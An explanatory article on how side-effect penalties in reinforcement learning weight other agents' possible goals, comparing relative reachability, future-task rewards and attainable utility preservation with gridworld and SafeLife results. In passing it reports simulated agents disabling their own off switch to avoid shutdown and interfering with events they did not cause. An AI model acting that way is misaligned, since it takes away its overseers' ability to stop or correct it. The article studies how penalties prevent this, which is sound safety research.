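# Choosing a probability distribution over other agents' possible goals in side-effect penalties

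## Where a side-effect penalty needs a distribution over goals

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent's actions reduce what it or others could still achieve in the same environment. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward usually covers little beyond the task itself. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room loses no reward for knocking over a vase on the way, and a program rewarded only for removing a virus loses none for deleting the owner's files. Designers cannot list all such side effects beforehand, so the penalty applies to lost possibilities in general.

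How much a lost possibility matters depends on what people want. A bystander is any person or agent, other than the acting agent, whose options the acting agent can affect. The designer seldom knows what the bystanders want, so the penalty has to cover many possible goals. A goal can be a state to reach, a set of states to reach, or a reward function to maximize. Someone has to choose the weights on the possible goals, which sum to one and form the goal distribution.

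### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

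A policy's value function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy. A state's attainable value for a goal is this total under the best policy for the goal. Suppose the goal is to reach one particular state, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. If the best route takes three steps, each certain to succeed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the attainable value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If no route exists, it is 0. For goals of this kind, attainable value is the same as reachability, which is how surely and quickly an agent can get from one state to another. If γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and the attainable value is the probability of ever arriving.

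### The baseline

To measure a loss, the designer also needs a baseline, a state to compare with the current one. The obvious choice, the agent's starting state, can cause interference, which means that the agent stops an event it did not cause in order to keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. After the meal, no state that contains the dish is reachable. Agents penalized for lost reachability relative to the starting state therefore took the dish off the belt.

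A better baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The customer eats in that case too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action removes that incentive, but may miss delayed damage. Doing nothing can also be harmful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. They regard the choice of baseline as unsolved.

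*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-state calculation suggesting that a designer can't avoid interference through a clever weighting of goals without a baseline. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and never returns, but the agent can keep it in the first. If the agent earns reward for keeping both states attainable, it prevents the move whenever the weight on the first state exceeds (1 − γ) times the weight on the second. With γ at 0.99, the second state would need at least a hundred times the weight of the first before the agent allowed the move.

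### The general formula and its free choices

Several of the best-known penalties share one form, which Krakovna and colleagues set out in their 2018 paper:

penalty = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) )

Here x runs over the goals, Vₓ is the attainable value of a state for goal x, wₓ is the weight on that goal, and f converts a difference in value into a loss. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, so β sets how much side effects count against the task. With a sensible β, a robot takes a few extra steps around a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

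The formula does not specify the set of goals. Krakovna and colleagues devised it for relative reachability, which treats every state of the world as a goal, while attainable utility preservation uses a set of arbitrary reward functions.

It also doesn't settle how to weight the goals. Both methods weight their goals equally. The 2018 paper notes that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggests learning the weights from human feedback in future work. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues again listed the choice of distribution as future work.

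Finally, the designer must decide how to turn many differences in value into one number. The function f can count only decreases, max(d, 0), or all changes, |d|. In one small simulated world with inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing every change also deters the agent from making improvements. The formula takes a weighted sum of these penalties, but a designer could instead use the largest single loss or something between the two.

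Adjusting β does not make up for a bad choice of weights. Doubling β doubles every penalty and leaves their order unchanged. If the weights penalize a trivial loss more than a serious one, a larger β gives the agent an even stronger incentive to avoid the trivial one. Lindner and colleagues similarly object that existing penalties measure the size of an agent's impact regardless of whether it is bad, neutral or good. Choosing the weights is one way a designer could account for that difference.

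### Whose options count

Attainable value depends on whose abilities are considered, and both of the penalties just named consider those of the acting agent. Relative reachability, for instance, depends on how many steps the robot would need to reach each state. Using the agent's own abilities is convenient because it learns about them anyway while it explores. They are also often a fair stand-in for other people's options. For example, if the robot can no longer put flowers in the vase, nobody else can either.

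The stand-in fails when abilities differ. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2022) tests this in a simulated kitchen where one agent cooks and leaves, and then another comes in to cook. In one scenario, the first agent contaminates the kitchen with peanut, and the second has a peanut allergy. An agent that considered only what it could do itself in the next round took one extra step to clean, and the allergic cook could not cook at all. An agent that considered the other cook's abilities took two extra steps to disinfect, and the other cook lost nothing. In another scenario, a tall agent that considered only itself put the salt on the top shelf, so its shorter successor needed an extra step. The considerate agent used a lower shelf, which took no more effort. In these tests, the considerate agent knew exactly what its successor would do and value, so the results show the benefit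 of getting bystanders' abilities right, but not how an agent would cope with real uncertainty about their goals.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) also focus on other people's options. They study an assistant that serves one user while a third party shares the space, and they measure the third party's empowerment, which is how strongly that person's actions influence the state some steps later. The assistant reduced it in 27 to 96 percent of their randomly generated grid layouts, depending on the conditions. They argue that reachability can miss such losses because a state may remain reachable only through someone else's actions.

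Empowerment is attractive because nobody needs to list any goals, but it doesn't remove the weighting problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, because one option replaces another. Alamdari and colleagues add that the measure may respond to features of the environment that no human wants to control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures a person's power by, roughly, the effective number of goals the person can attain, which requires a set of possible goals first.

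### A distribution over unknown value functions

*Be Considerate* represents uncertainty about bystanders with a finite set of value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. Each V may belong to a different person, or all of them may be guesses about one person, and a single V may combine the interests of several people. The designer does not have to specify how many bystanders there are or what actions they can take, or assume that they act optimally.

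The acting agent goes first and finishes in some state s′, after which the others take over. On finishing, it receives an addition to its own reward:

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all the value functions in the set. The number α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call a caring coefficient, plays the same role as β. In this form, the added term also rewards the agent for helping. In another kitchen scenario, the agent spent one extra step turning on an oven that it did not need, which saved the next cook two steps.

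To discourage harm without paying for help, they replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A line of algebra connects this to the general formula:

min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) = V(s₀) − max( V(s₀) − V(s′), 0 )

The agent cannot change V(s₀), so only the second term affects its behavior. That term is the loss in the general formula, with the starting state as the baseline, an f that counts only decreases, and P(V) in the place of the weights. (A further variant considers only the worst case among the value functions with positive probability.)

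A mail-room example in the same paper shows how the probabilities affect the agent's behavior. It uses a distribution over skills that bystanders may want to exercise, in this case fetching a package. Five agents are equally likely to come for a package later, and each would need the key that the acting agent has just used. Two of them can access the nearest place to leave the key, four can access a second place, and all five can access a distant third. The acting agent left the key in the nearest place when α₂ was 1, in the second when it was 5, and in the third when it was 25. If the designer had put all the probability on the two agents with access to the nearest place, the acting agent would have had no reason to go further at any value of α₂.

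The equal probabilities in that example are stipulated, but for a real kitchen or office a designer would need some way to obtain the probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, *Be Considerate* by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), lists as a limitation that it does not address how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution. It mentions watching the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources, but develops none of them. The 2022 version warns that an inaccurate distribution may lead the agent to neglect or harm bystanders. It also notes that equal probabilities do not give two people equal influence if their rewards are on different scales, such as up to 100 for one and up to 1 for the other. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to a robot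 chef in a student kitchen and again takes P(V) as given.

### The vase-and-pebble example

We can compute the effects of different goal distributions in a toy case. A tenant's flat contains a vase, which is either intact or broken, and a pebble, which lies in one of 100 places, so there are 2 × 100 = 200 states. The vase starts intact, and all 200 states are reachable because anyone in the flat can move the pebble or break the vase.

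A robot has to carry a laundry basket through a flat, and two shortcuts would save it time. One would break a vase beyond repair, and the other would spill glue on a pebble, permanently fixing it in place.

| Shortcuts the robot takes | States still reachable | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | Vase intact or broken, pebble anywhere |
| Breaks the vase | 100 | Vase broken, pebble anywhere |
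| Glues the pebble | 2 | Pebble fixed in place, vase intact or broken |
| Both | 1 | Vase broken, pebble fixed in place |

A few assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The baseline is the robot doing nothing, which leaves all 200 states reachable. The tenant and the robot can do the same things in the flat, so it makes no difference whose options the designer counts. Nothing is discounted, so each state has value 1 if it is reachable and 0 if it isn't. Neither shortcut makes any new state reachable, so it doesn't matter whether f counts only decreases or all changes.

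The remaining choices are the goals, their weights and the aggregation rule. Most people would guess that the tenant cares more about the vase than about the pebble. Those three choices determine whether the robot receives a larger penalty for breaking the vase than for gluing the pebble.

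## Giving every state equal weight as a goal

A designer who knows nothing about what bystanders want can treat every state of the world as a goal and give each the same weight, 1/|S| for a world with |S| states. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind built two methods on this choice. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. The future-task method rewards it for tasks that someone could still carry out later.

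### Relative reachability

The method needs a reachability function R(s; x), the attainable value of state s when the goal is to reach state x. With discounting, this is the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the journey takes, and the agent can compute it by working backwards from x. R(x; x) is 1, and for every other state s,

R(s; x) = γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′; x)

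The sum averages over the states s′ to which an action a might lead, and the maximum picks the best action.

The penalty for being in state s when the baseline state is b is the general formula with equal weights and an f that counts only decreases:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper on the method, leaves out the division by |S|. This omission doesn't change the relative weights, and the designer can compensate for it by changing β.

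For example, a room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. At the start both vases are intact and all four states are reachable. Breaking one vase rules out the two states in which that vase is intact, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. Breaking the other as well leaves only one reachable state, and the penalty rises to 3/4. With discounting, the penalty for breaking one vase is (1 + γ)/4, which is slightly less than 1/2, because one of the two lost states was initially a step away.

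Because of the zero in the formula, the agent gets no credit for making new states reachable. Suppose that, in the same room, vase 2 would have broken had the agent done nothing, and the agent saves it but breaks vase 1. The state with only vase 2 broken is reachable from the baseline but not from the agent's current state, so the penalty is 1/4. The state with only vase 1 broken has become reachable, but that doesn't reduce the penalty.

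In a large world, an agent may be unable to reach a goal state exactly but able to reach a very similar one. For such cases, Krakovna and colleagues define a variant in which the agent earns partial credit, e^(−δ), for reaching a state at distance δ from the goal. The designer then has to choose the distance measure, which is another way of deciding which differences between states matter.

### Reversibility puts all the weight on one state

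An older way to discourage side effects is to penalize the agent when it can no longer return to its starting state s₀. In the general formula, this reversibility penalty corresponds to a goal distribution with a weight of 1 on s₀ and 0 on every other state, which gives a penalty of 1 − R(s; s₀).

With a single goal, the penalty can't grow once that goal is out of reach. A robot making an omelette has to break an egg, after which it can't restore the starting state. The reversibility penalty is then at its maximum, so setting the kitchen on fire doesn't increase it. If every state has equal weight, the fire does increase the penalty, because it makes many more states unreachable than breaking the egg did.

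Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world called Box, where a box blocks the agent's path to its destination. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the starting state after either push, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. The agent earned 50 for arriving and lost 1 for each move. Its final score also included a deduction, hidden from the agent, of 10 if the box ended up in a corner, so the short route scored 35 and the longer one 43. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored 43 for values of β between 0.05 and 2. Agents with the reversibility penalty didn't learn the longer route at any value of β.

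*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of later experiments in the same worlds, reports that agents penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable put the box in the corner with every baseline tested. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described the underlying issue as one of degree. A box against a wall can still move in some directions, while a box in a corner can't move at all, but a test with one goal state treats the two as equally bad.

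The equal-weight distribution includes the starting state as one of its goals, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that it penalizes every side effect that a reversibility penalty does. This is correct, but the two penalties can differ greatly in size. An action that makes only the starting state unreachable has a reversibility penalty of 1 but an equal-weight penalty of 1/|S|.

Equal weights also distinguish only weakly between large and small losses. A room with a hundred vases, each intact or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Breaking one vase rules out half of them, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty for breaking all hundred is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The agent always has some reason to spare the next vase, but that reason is weak after the first few.

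### Future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to fit people's intuitions about side effects. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a similar measure from the reason side effects matter: someone may later want to do something else in the same place. A broken vase would not matter, for example, in a room that nobody would ever use again.

They model this as two tasks in a row. The agent knows its current task. The future task is unknown, and it starts from whatever state the agent leaves behind. A distribution F gives the probability of each possible future task, and they set F(i) = 1/|S|, so that every state is equally likely to be the next goal. Their extra reward for being in state s is

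r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ(s) is the attainable value of s for future task i, which is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy. The factor D(s) reflects when the future task might begin. It is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the discount factor γ is interpreted as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

Each future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal state and 0 otherwise, while the current task can have any reward function. Krakovna and colleagues expect these binary goals to cover most of what people might want, since complicated tasks can often be broken into simple ones. For example, if the agent leaves two vases intact, someone can later do a task that needs both. Binary goals also simplify the mathematics, because the proofs rely on the number of steps to a goal state.

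The argument from breaking tasks down works best when the agent preserves everything. When the agent has to give something up, the share of states it loses may not match how much a person loses if their goal is more complicated than reaching a single state.

A NeurIPS reviewer also objected to Krakovna and colleagues that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue, whereas a reversibility test would cover unforeseen damage automatically. Using all states as goals largely answers this, as long as the state descriptions include the statues. If they leave a statue out, a reversibility test misses it too. Another reviewer asked whether an agent would ever cook eggs for breakfast if someone might later want them for a cake. With a high β it would not, so the designer has to lower β until the agent does its task, but this also weakens the protection of everything else.

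### How the weights decide behavior without a baseline

The reward above has no baseline, so it can lead to interference. To define an interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero, leaving only the future-task reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their two-state example, in which the world moves from x₀ to x₁ for good unless the agent keeps it in x₀, shows how much depends on F. One can think of x₀ as a dish on the sushi belt and x₁ as the dish after the customer has eaten it. There are two possible future tasks, being in x₀ (goal 0) and being in x₁ (goal 1), with these attainable values:

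| Current state | Value for goal 0 | Value for goal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | γ |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |

The future-task reward at each step is therefore

in x₀: (1 − γ) · β · ( F(0) + γF(1) )

in x₁: (1 − γ) · β · F(1)

Both policies start in x₀, so they earn the same at first. After that, one policy stays in x₀ and the other is in x₁. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which cancels the factor 1 − γ. From those later steps the agent earns

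by staying: γ · β · ( F(0) + γF(1) )

by letting the world move on: γ · β · F(1)

Staying earns more exactly when F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1).

With γ at 0.99 and equal weights, F(0) + γF(1) is 0.995 and F(1) is 0.5, so interfering earns almost twice as much. To remove the incentive to interfere, goal 1 would need a hundred times the weight of goal 0, or a probability of about 0.990. With γ at 0.9, ten times the weight would be enough. The weights must be so unequal because staying in x₀ only delays goal 1 by a step, while moving to x₁ rules out goal 0 forever.

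Without a baseline, the goal distribution alone can determine whether the agent takes the customer's dish. To prevent this by weighting, a designer would have to put almost no weight on any goal that ordinary events will rule out. The designer would need to know those events in advance, and the weighting would also leave those goals unprotected from the agent.

### Filtering the goals with a baseline

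Krakovna and colleagues instead add a baseline that filters out such goals. They imagine a reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. When the future task begins, the real agent and the reference agent both head for the goal state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets its reward only when both are there. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the future task's value is the expectation of γ^max(N, N′).

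The agent therefore earns nothing for preserving a goal that would have become unreachable anyway. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ and can't reach x₀, so neither policy earns anything for goal 0. For goal 1, in the same units as before, staying in x₀ earns γF(1), and the default policy, which lets the world move to x₁, earns F(1). The default policy is now at least as good for any choice of weights.

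This holds for every deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. Under the waiting rule, no policy can earn more on any goal than the reference agent could alone, and the default policy earns exactly that much. The proof does not depend on F, so with the filter in place the weights no longer affect whether the agent interferes, though they still affect which side effects it avoids.

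In a deterministic environment the filtered value is also the smaller of the two attainable values, min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b) ), where b is the reference agent's state. By the same algebra that applied to *Be Considerate*, the weighted sum over goals becomes

Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(b) − Σᵢ F(i) · max( Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s), 0 )

The agent can't influence the first sum, because the reference agent has followed the default policy from the beginning. With equal weights, the second sum is the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore say the two methods produce the same incentives.

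The equivalence is not exact, because the two methods treat the length of the current task differently. A relative reachability agent receives the full penalty at every step until its task ends, which gives it a further reason to finish quickly. In the future-task method, the factors D(s) keep the total weight on future tasks the same however long the current task takes. The equivalence also fails if the designer recomputes the baseline from the agent's latest state, because the agent's actions then affect the first sum. The agent could raise that sum by keeping the dish off the belt.

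Randomness causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose a person walking into a room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the vase break in the cases where the person would have knocked it over, and avoid breaking it in the rest, so it needs to know which case it is in. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers that drive a simulation, but they don't know how to do the equivalent outside a simulation.

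### Gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it earns 1 for each goal it achieves, such as reaching a cell or collecting a coin. They used four kinds of world:

- Sushi is the restaurant described earlier. The agent has an unrelated destination, so taking the dish off the belt means a detour.
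- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path, and the agent can walk around it.
- Box is the world described above, with a box that can end up stuck in a corner.
- In Soko-coin, boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The quickest routes leave the boxes stuck against walls. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. They estimated the future-task reward from a sample of 10 possible goals, with γ set to 0.99. For each method, the team tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward. Training lasted 50,000 episodes, except in Soko-coin, where it lasted a million. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode,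 over the last 1,000 episodes and 10 repetitions.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent in the table converged to the best policy for its combined reward, so the differences come from the incentives, not from poor learning. Reversibility works in Vase, where the agent can finish its task without doing anything irreversible. It fails in Box and Soko-coin, where every way of finishing the task makes the starting state unreachable. The future-task agents move the boxes carefully because some of the equally weighted goals have the boxes in other places.

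The reversibility agent's good result in Sushi is an accident of the design. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can't restore the starting state. Its reversibility reward is always zero, so taking the dish gains it nothing. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a similar result as avoiding interference "for the wrong reason".

In a version of Soko-coin with three boxes, agents with no extra reward and agents with the reversibility reward each caused three side effects per episode. The exact future-task method ran out of memory in this version. A learned approximation could run, but it avoided side effects less reliably.

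These experiments are good evidence for spreading the weight over many states instead of putting it all on the starting state. They are much weaker evidence for spreading it equally, because none of the agents in the table used unequal weights over the same set of states. The worlds also contain only a few objects, nearly all of which the designers thought worth protecting. Schimpf and Fluri object more broadly in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the evidence for both methods comes from a few small environments and that neither method guarantees which side effects it prevents. Both methods also require the agent to observe the complete state of the world, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

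### Penalties for the vase and the pebble

The vase-and-pebble example contains one object worth protecting and one that hardly anyone would care about. With equal weights, the penalty is the share of the 200 states that the robot has made unreachable. The last column gives the reversibility penalty for comparison.

| Shortcuts the robot takes | States lost | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with all weight on the starting state |
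|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Glues the pebble | 198 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both | 199 | 0.995 | 1 |

The penalty for gluing the pebble is almost twice the penalty for breaking the vase because the pebble has a hundred possible places and the vase has two conditions. The reversibility penalty ranks the two actions as most people would expect, but only because the pebble happened to be in its starting place when it was glued. The 200 states include the pebble's place but not whether it can move. If the robot had nudged the pebble to a new place before spilling the glue, the reversibility penalty would have been 1 for the pebble too.

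Suppose that each shortcut saves time worth 1 unit of reward, and that the robot loses reward equal to β times the penalty once, at the end of its errand. If only the vase is in its way, it breaks the vase whenever β is below 2. If only the pebble is in its way, it spills the glue whenever β is below about 1.01. For any β between about 1.01 and 2, the robot therefore breaks vases but walks around pebbles.

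If the pebble and the vase are both in the robot's way, it glues the pebble and breaks the vase when β is below about 2.01, and does neither when β is higher. Once the pebble is stuck, only two states remain reachable, so breaking the vase adds just 0.005 to the penalty.

### Why the weights are equal

Krakovna and colleagues call their choice "a simple uniform prior" and give practical reasons for it. They argue that possible future tasks are easier to define than side effects, and that if every state is a goal, the agent can work out the reward by itself as it learns about its environment. The designer does not have to foresee particular kinds of damage. Some competing methods require the designer to list relevant features of the world, which Krakovna and colleagues consider an extra burden.

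None of these is a reason to think that people's goals are spread evenly over states, and the researchers do not claim that they are. For both methods, they suggested eventually learning the weights from human feedback, in which people compare or rate an agent's behavior and a program infers what they prefer.

On AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure of side effects probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. She mentioned researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter a great deal if it is some special kind of water. Equal weights over the same states give the same penalty in both cases.

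Krakovna thought such information could come in through the weights or through the description of the states. The weights could be higher for future tasks that are more likely or more important to people. A task can be important even if it is unlikely, such as using a fire escape. As for the states, nobody wants a robot to preserve the exact position of every air molecule in a room. She thought the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. If some people prefer green vases to red ones, it should record a vase's color, but it can leave out the positions of its molecules.

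She hoped that a household robot trained on ordinary tasks would learn suitable features, and that designers could then define the goals as combinations of those features. She thought equal weights might be sufficient if the description was good enough, but she wasn't sure and had not tried to implement the idea.

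## Using randomly generated reward functions as the goals

Few real preferences are for one exact state. People usually accept many states of a room and like some better than others. A reward function can express this by giving each state a number. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses reward functions as its goals, and its designers generate them at random rather than trying to guess what anyone wants.

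The idea comes from a 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The ideal version of the measure covered every computable reward function. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli turned the idea into a method that needs only a short list of reward functions in *Conservative Agency* (2019).

### How AUP computes its penalty

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Alex Turner explained the penalty as a measure of how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The designer first supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions, called the auxiliary set. These serve only to compute the penalty and don't define the agent's task. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), which is the attainable value for auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for that reward. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing for one step:

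penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

In terms of the general formula, AUP weights its goals equally, counts both gains and losses, and uses the baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable values become reachabilities if the auxiliary set has one reward function per state, which gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect that reward only once per episode.

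The absolute size of a reward is arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scaling term, the total attainable value if the agent does nothing:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The agent then receives its task reward minus β · penalty / scale. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change this result. The scaling also gives β a natural upper limit in worlds where the episode ends once the agent reaches its destination. After that the agent can earn no auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing equals the scaling term. A task reward of 1 therefore becomes 1 − β, which is negative if β is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

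Turner and colleagues generate each auxiliary reward function by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every state, independently and uniformly. In a flat with 200 states, one goal is a list of 200 random numbers, and two nearly identical states can get very different ones. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post about the experiments, calls these goals "nonsensical garbage" and points out that the penalty estimates an average over all the functions the procedure could have produced. The goal distribution is therefore uniform over reward functions, and the auxiliary set is a sample from it.

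### Why random goals might protect the right one

The 2019 paper starts with designers who give an agent a faulty reward function, then notice the problem and correct it. The correction comes too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken equipment it needs to pursue the correct reward function. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward function even before anyone has written it down.

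Turner and colleagues suggest that random goals can work because the attainable values for different rewards tend to rise and fall together. In their everyday examples, someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, and an hour of reading is an hour not spent learning woodworking. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor. If the correlation is strong enough, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even though the auxiliary set doesn't contain it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents this as a hope and also recasts the problem as a game in which the agent learns its objective only after it starts acting.

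*Towards a New Impact Measure* attributes the correlation to power, meaning the resources and freedom of action that help with almost any goal. It speculates that for advanced agents the content of the auxiliary rewards may hardly matter, and that a single function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on might be enough. But a robot stays switched on after breaking a vase, so this function would give a penalty of zero. The argument from power is much more convincing for money, time or electricity than for objects that matter to only a few goals.

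### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options is the Box world under another name.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path and disappears if the agent bumps into them.
- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. It should leave the switch alone, even though it then can't finish its task.
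- Offset is the conveyor-belt test in which the agent should not put the rescued vase back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not block it.

Completing the task was worth 1, and a side effect lowered the final score by 2, though the agent did not observe the deduction. The standard auxiliary set contained 30 random reward functions, with γ at 0.996 and β at 0.67. An agent first learned the attainable values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Most versions then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, comparing the result of acting once and then waiting to the result of waiting the whole time.

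| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, counting only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
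| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Without planning, AUP compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step. After that step, the best policy for most auxiliary rewards disables the switch anyway, so the two options look almost the same. The version that counts only decreases fails instead because disabling the switch raises the attainable values, and this version ignores increases.

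Turner and colleagues also varied the size of the auxiliary set in the version without planning and found that five random functions were enough. They take this as support for the correlation hypothesis, because without a correlation they would expect to need an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". Small samples did the most harm in Options, which has considerably more states than the other worlds.

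This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A box in a corner makes a large share of the states in a small world unreachable, and a loss that large will lower the attainable value for most random rewards, whether or not they relate to what people want. A harder test would involve a side effect that people care about a great deal but that leaves most of the agent's options open. None of the five worlds was built to distinguish harm to what people care about from a loss of options.

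The table also doesn't show that random rewards are better goals than single states. Relative reachability passes Options and Damage, and Turner and colleagues attribute its two failures to its baseline and to its counting only decreases. They expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices for both. In the 2018 post's gridworld tests, the auxiliary set consisted of single-state goals.

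### A single random goal in SafeLife

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe in *SafeLife 1.0*, is a much larger test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Other patterns, made of green cells, don't affect its reward but are often fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the final positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one pattern adds 4 to the score.

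With billions of possible states, an agent can't learn the value of a reward function that gives each state an unrelated random number. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore used a different kind of random goal. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, recording what it saw. They used the recordings to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while β rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

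A simpler version, the random projection, had no autoencoder. It shrank the image, multiplied the brightness of each pixel by a random weight and added up the results to get the reward.

The table compares both versions with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. Side effects are a percentage of PPO's.

| Task | Task reward with the autoencoder goal | Side effects, autoencoder goal | Side effects, random projection |
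|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | higher than PPO | 28% | slightly below 100% |
| Remove red cells (easy) | about the same | about 75% | about 100% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | slightly above 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO | 39% | 52% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a naive penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. It prevented more side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, where the scenery is static and the penalty closely matches the side-effect score. But it earned less task reward, and when new cells appeared at random it usually earned none. AUP penalizes changes less when the agent can reverse them. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that the agent can undo in one step changes the attainable value by at most 1. With the discount factor of 0.97 used here, that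 value can reach about 33.

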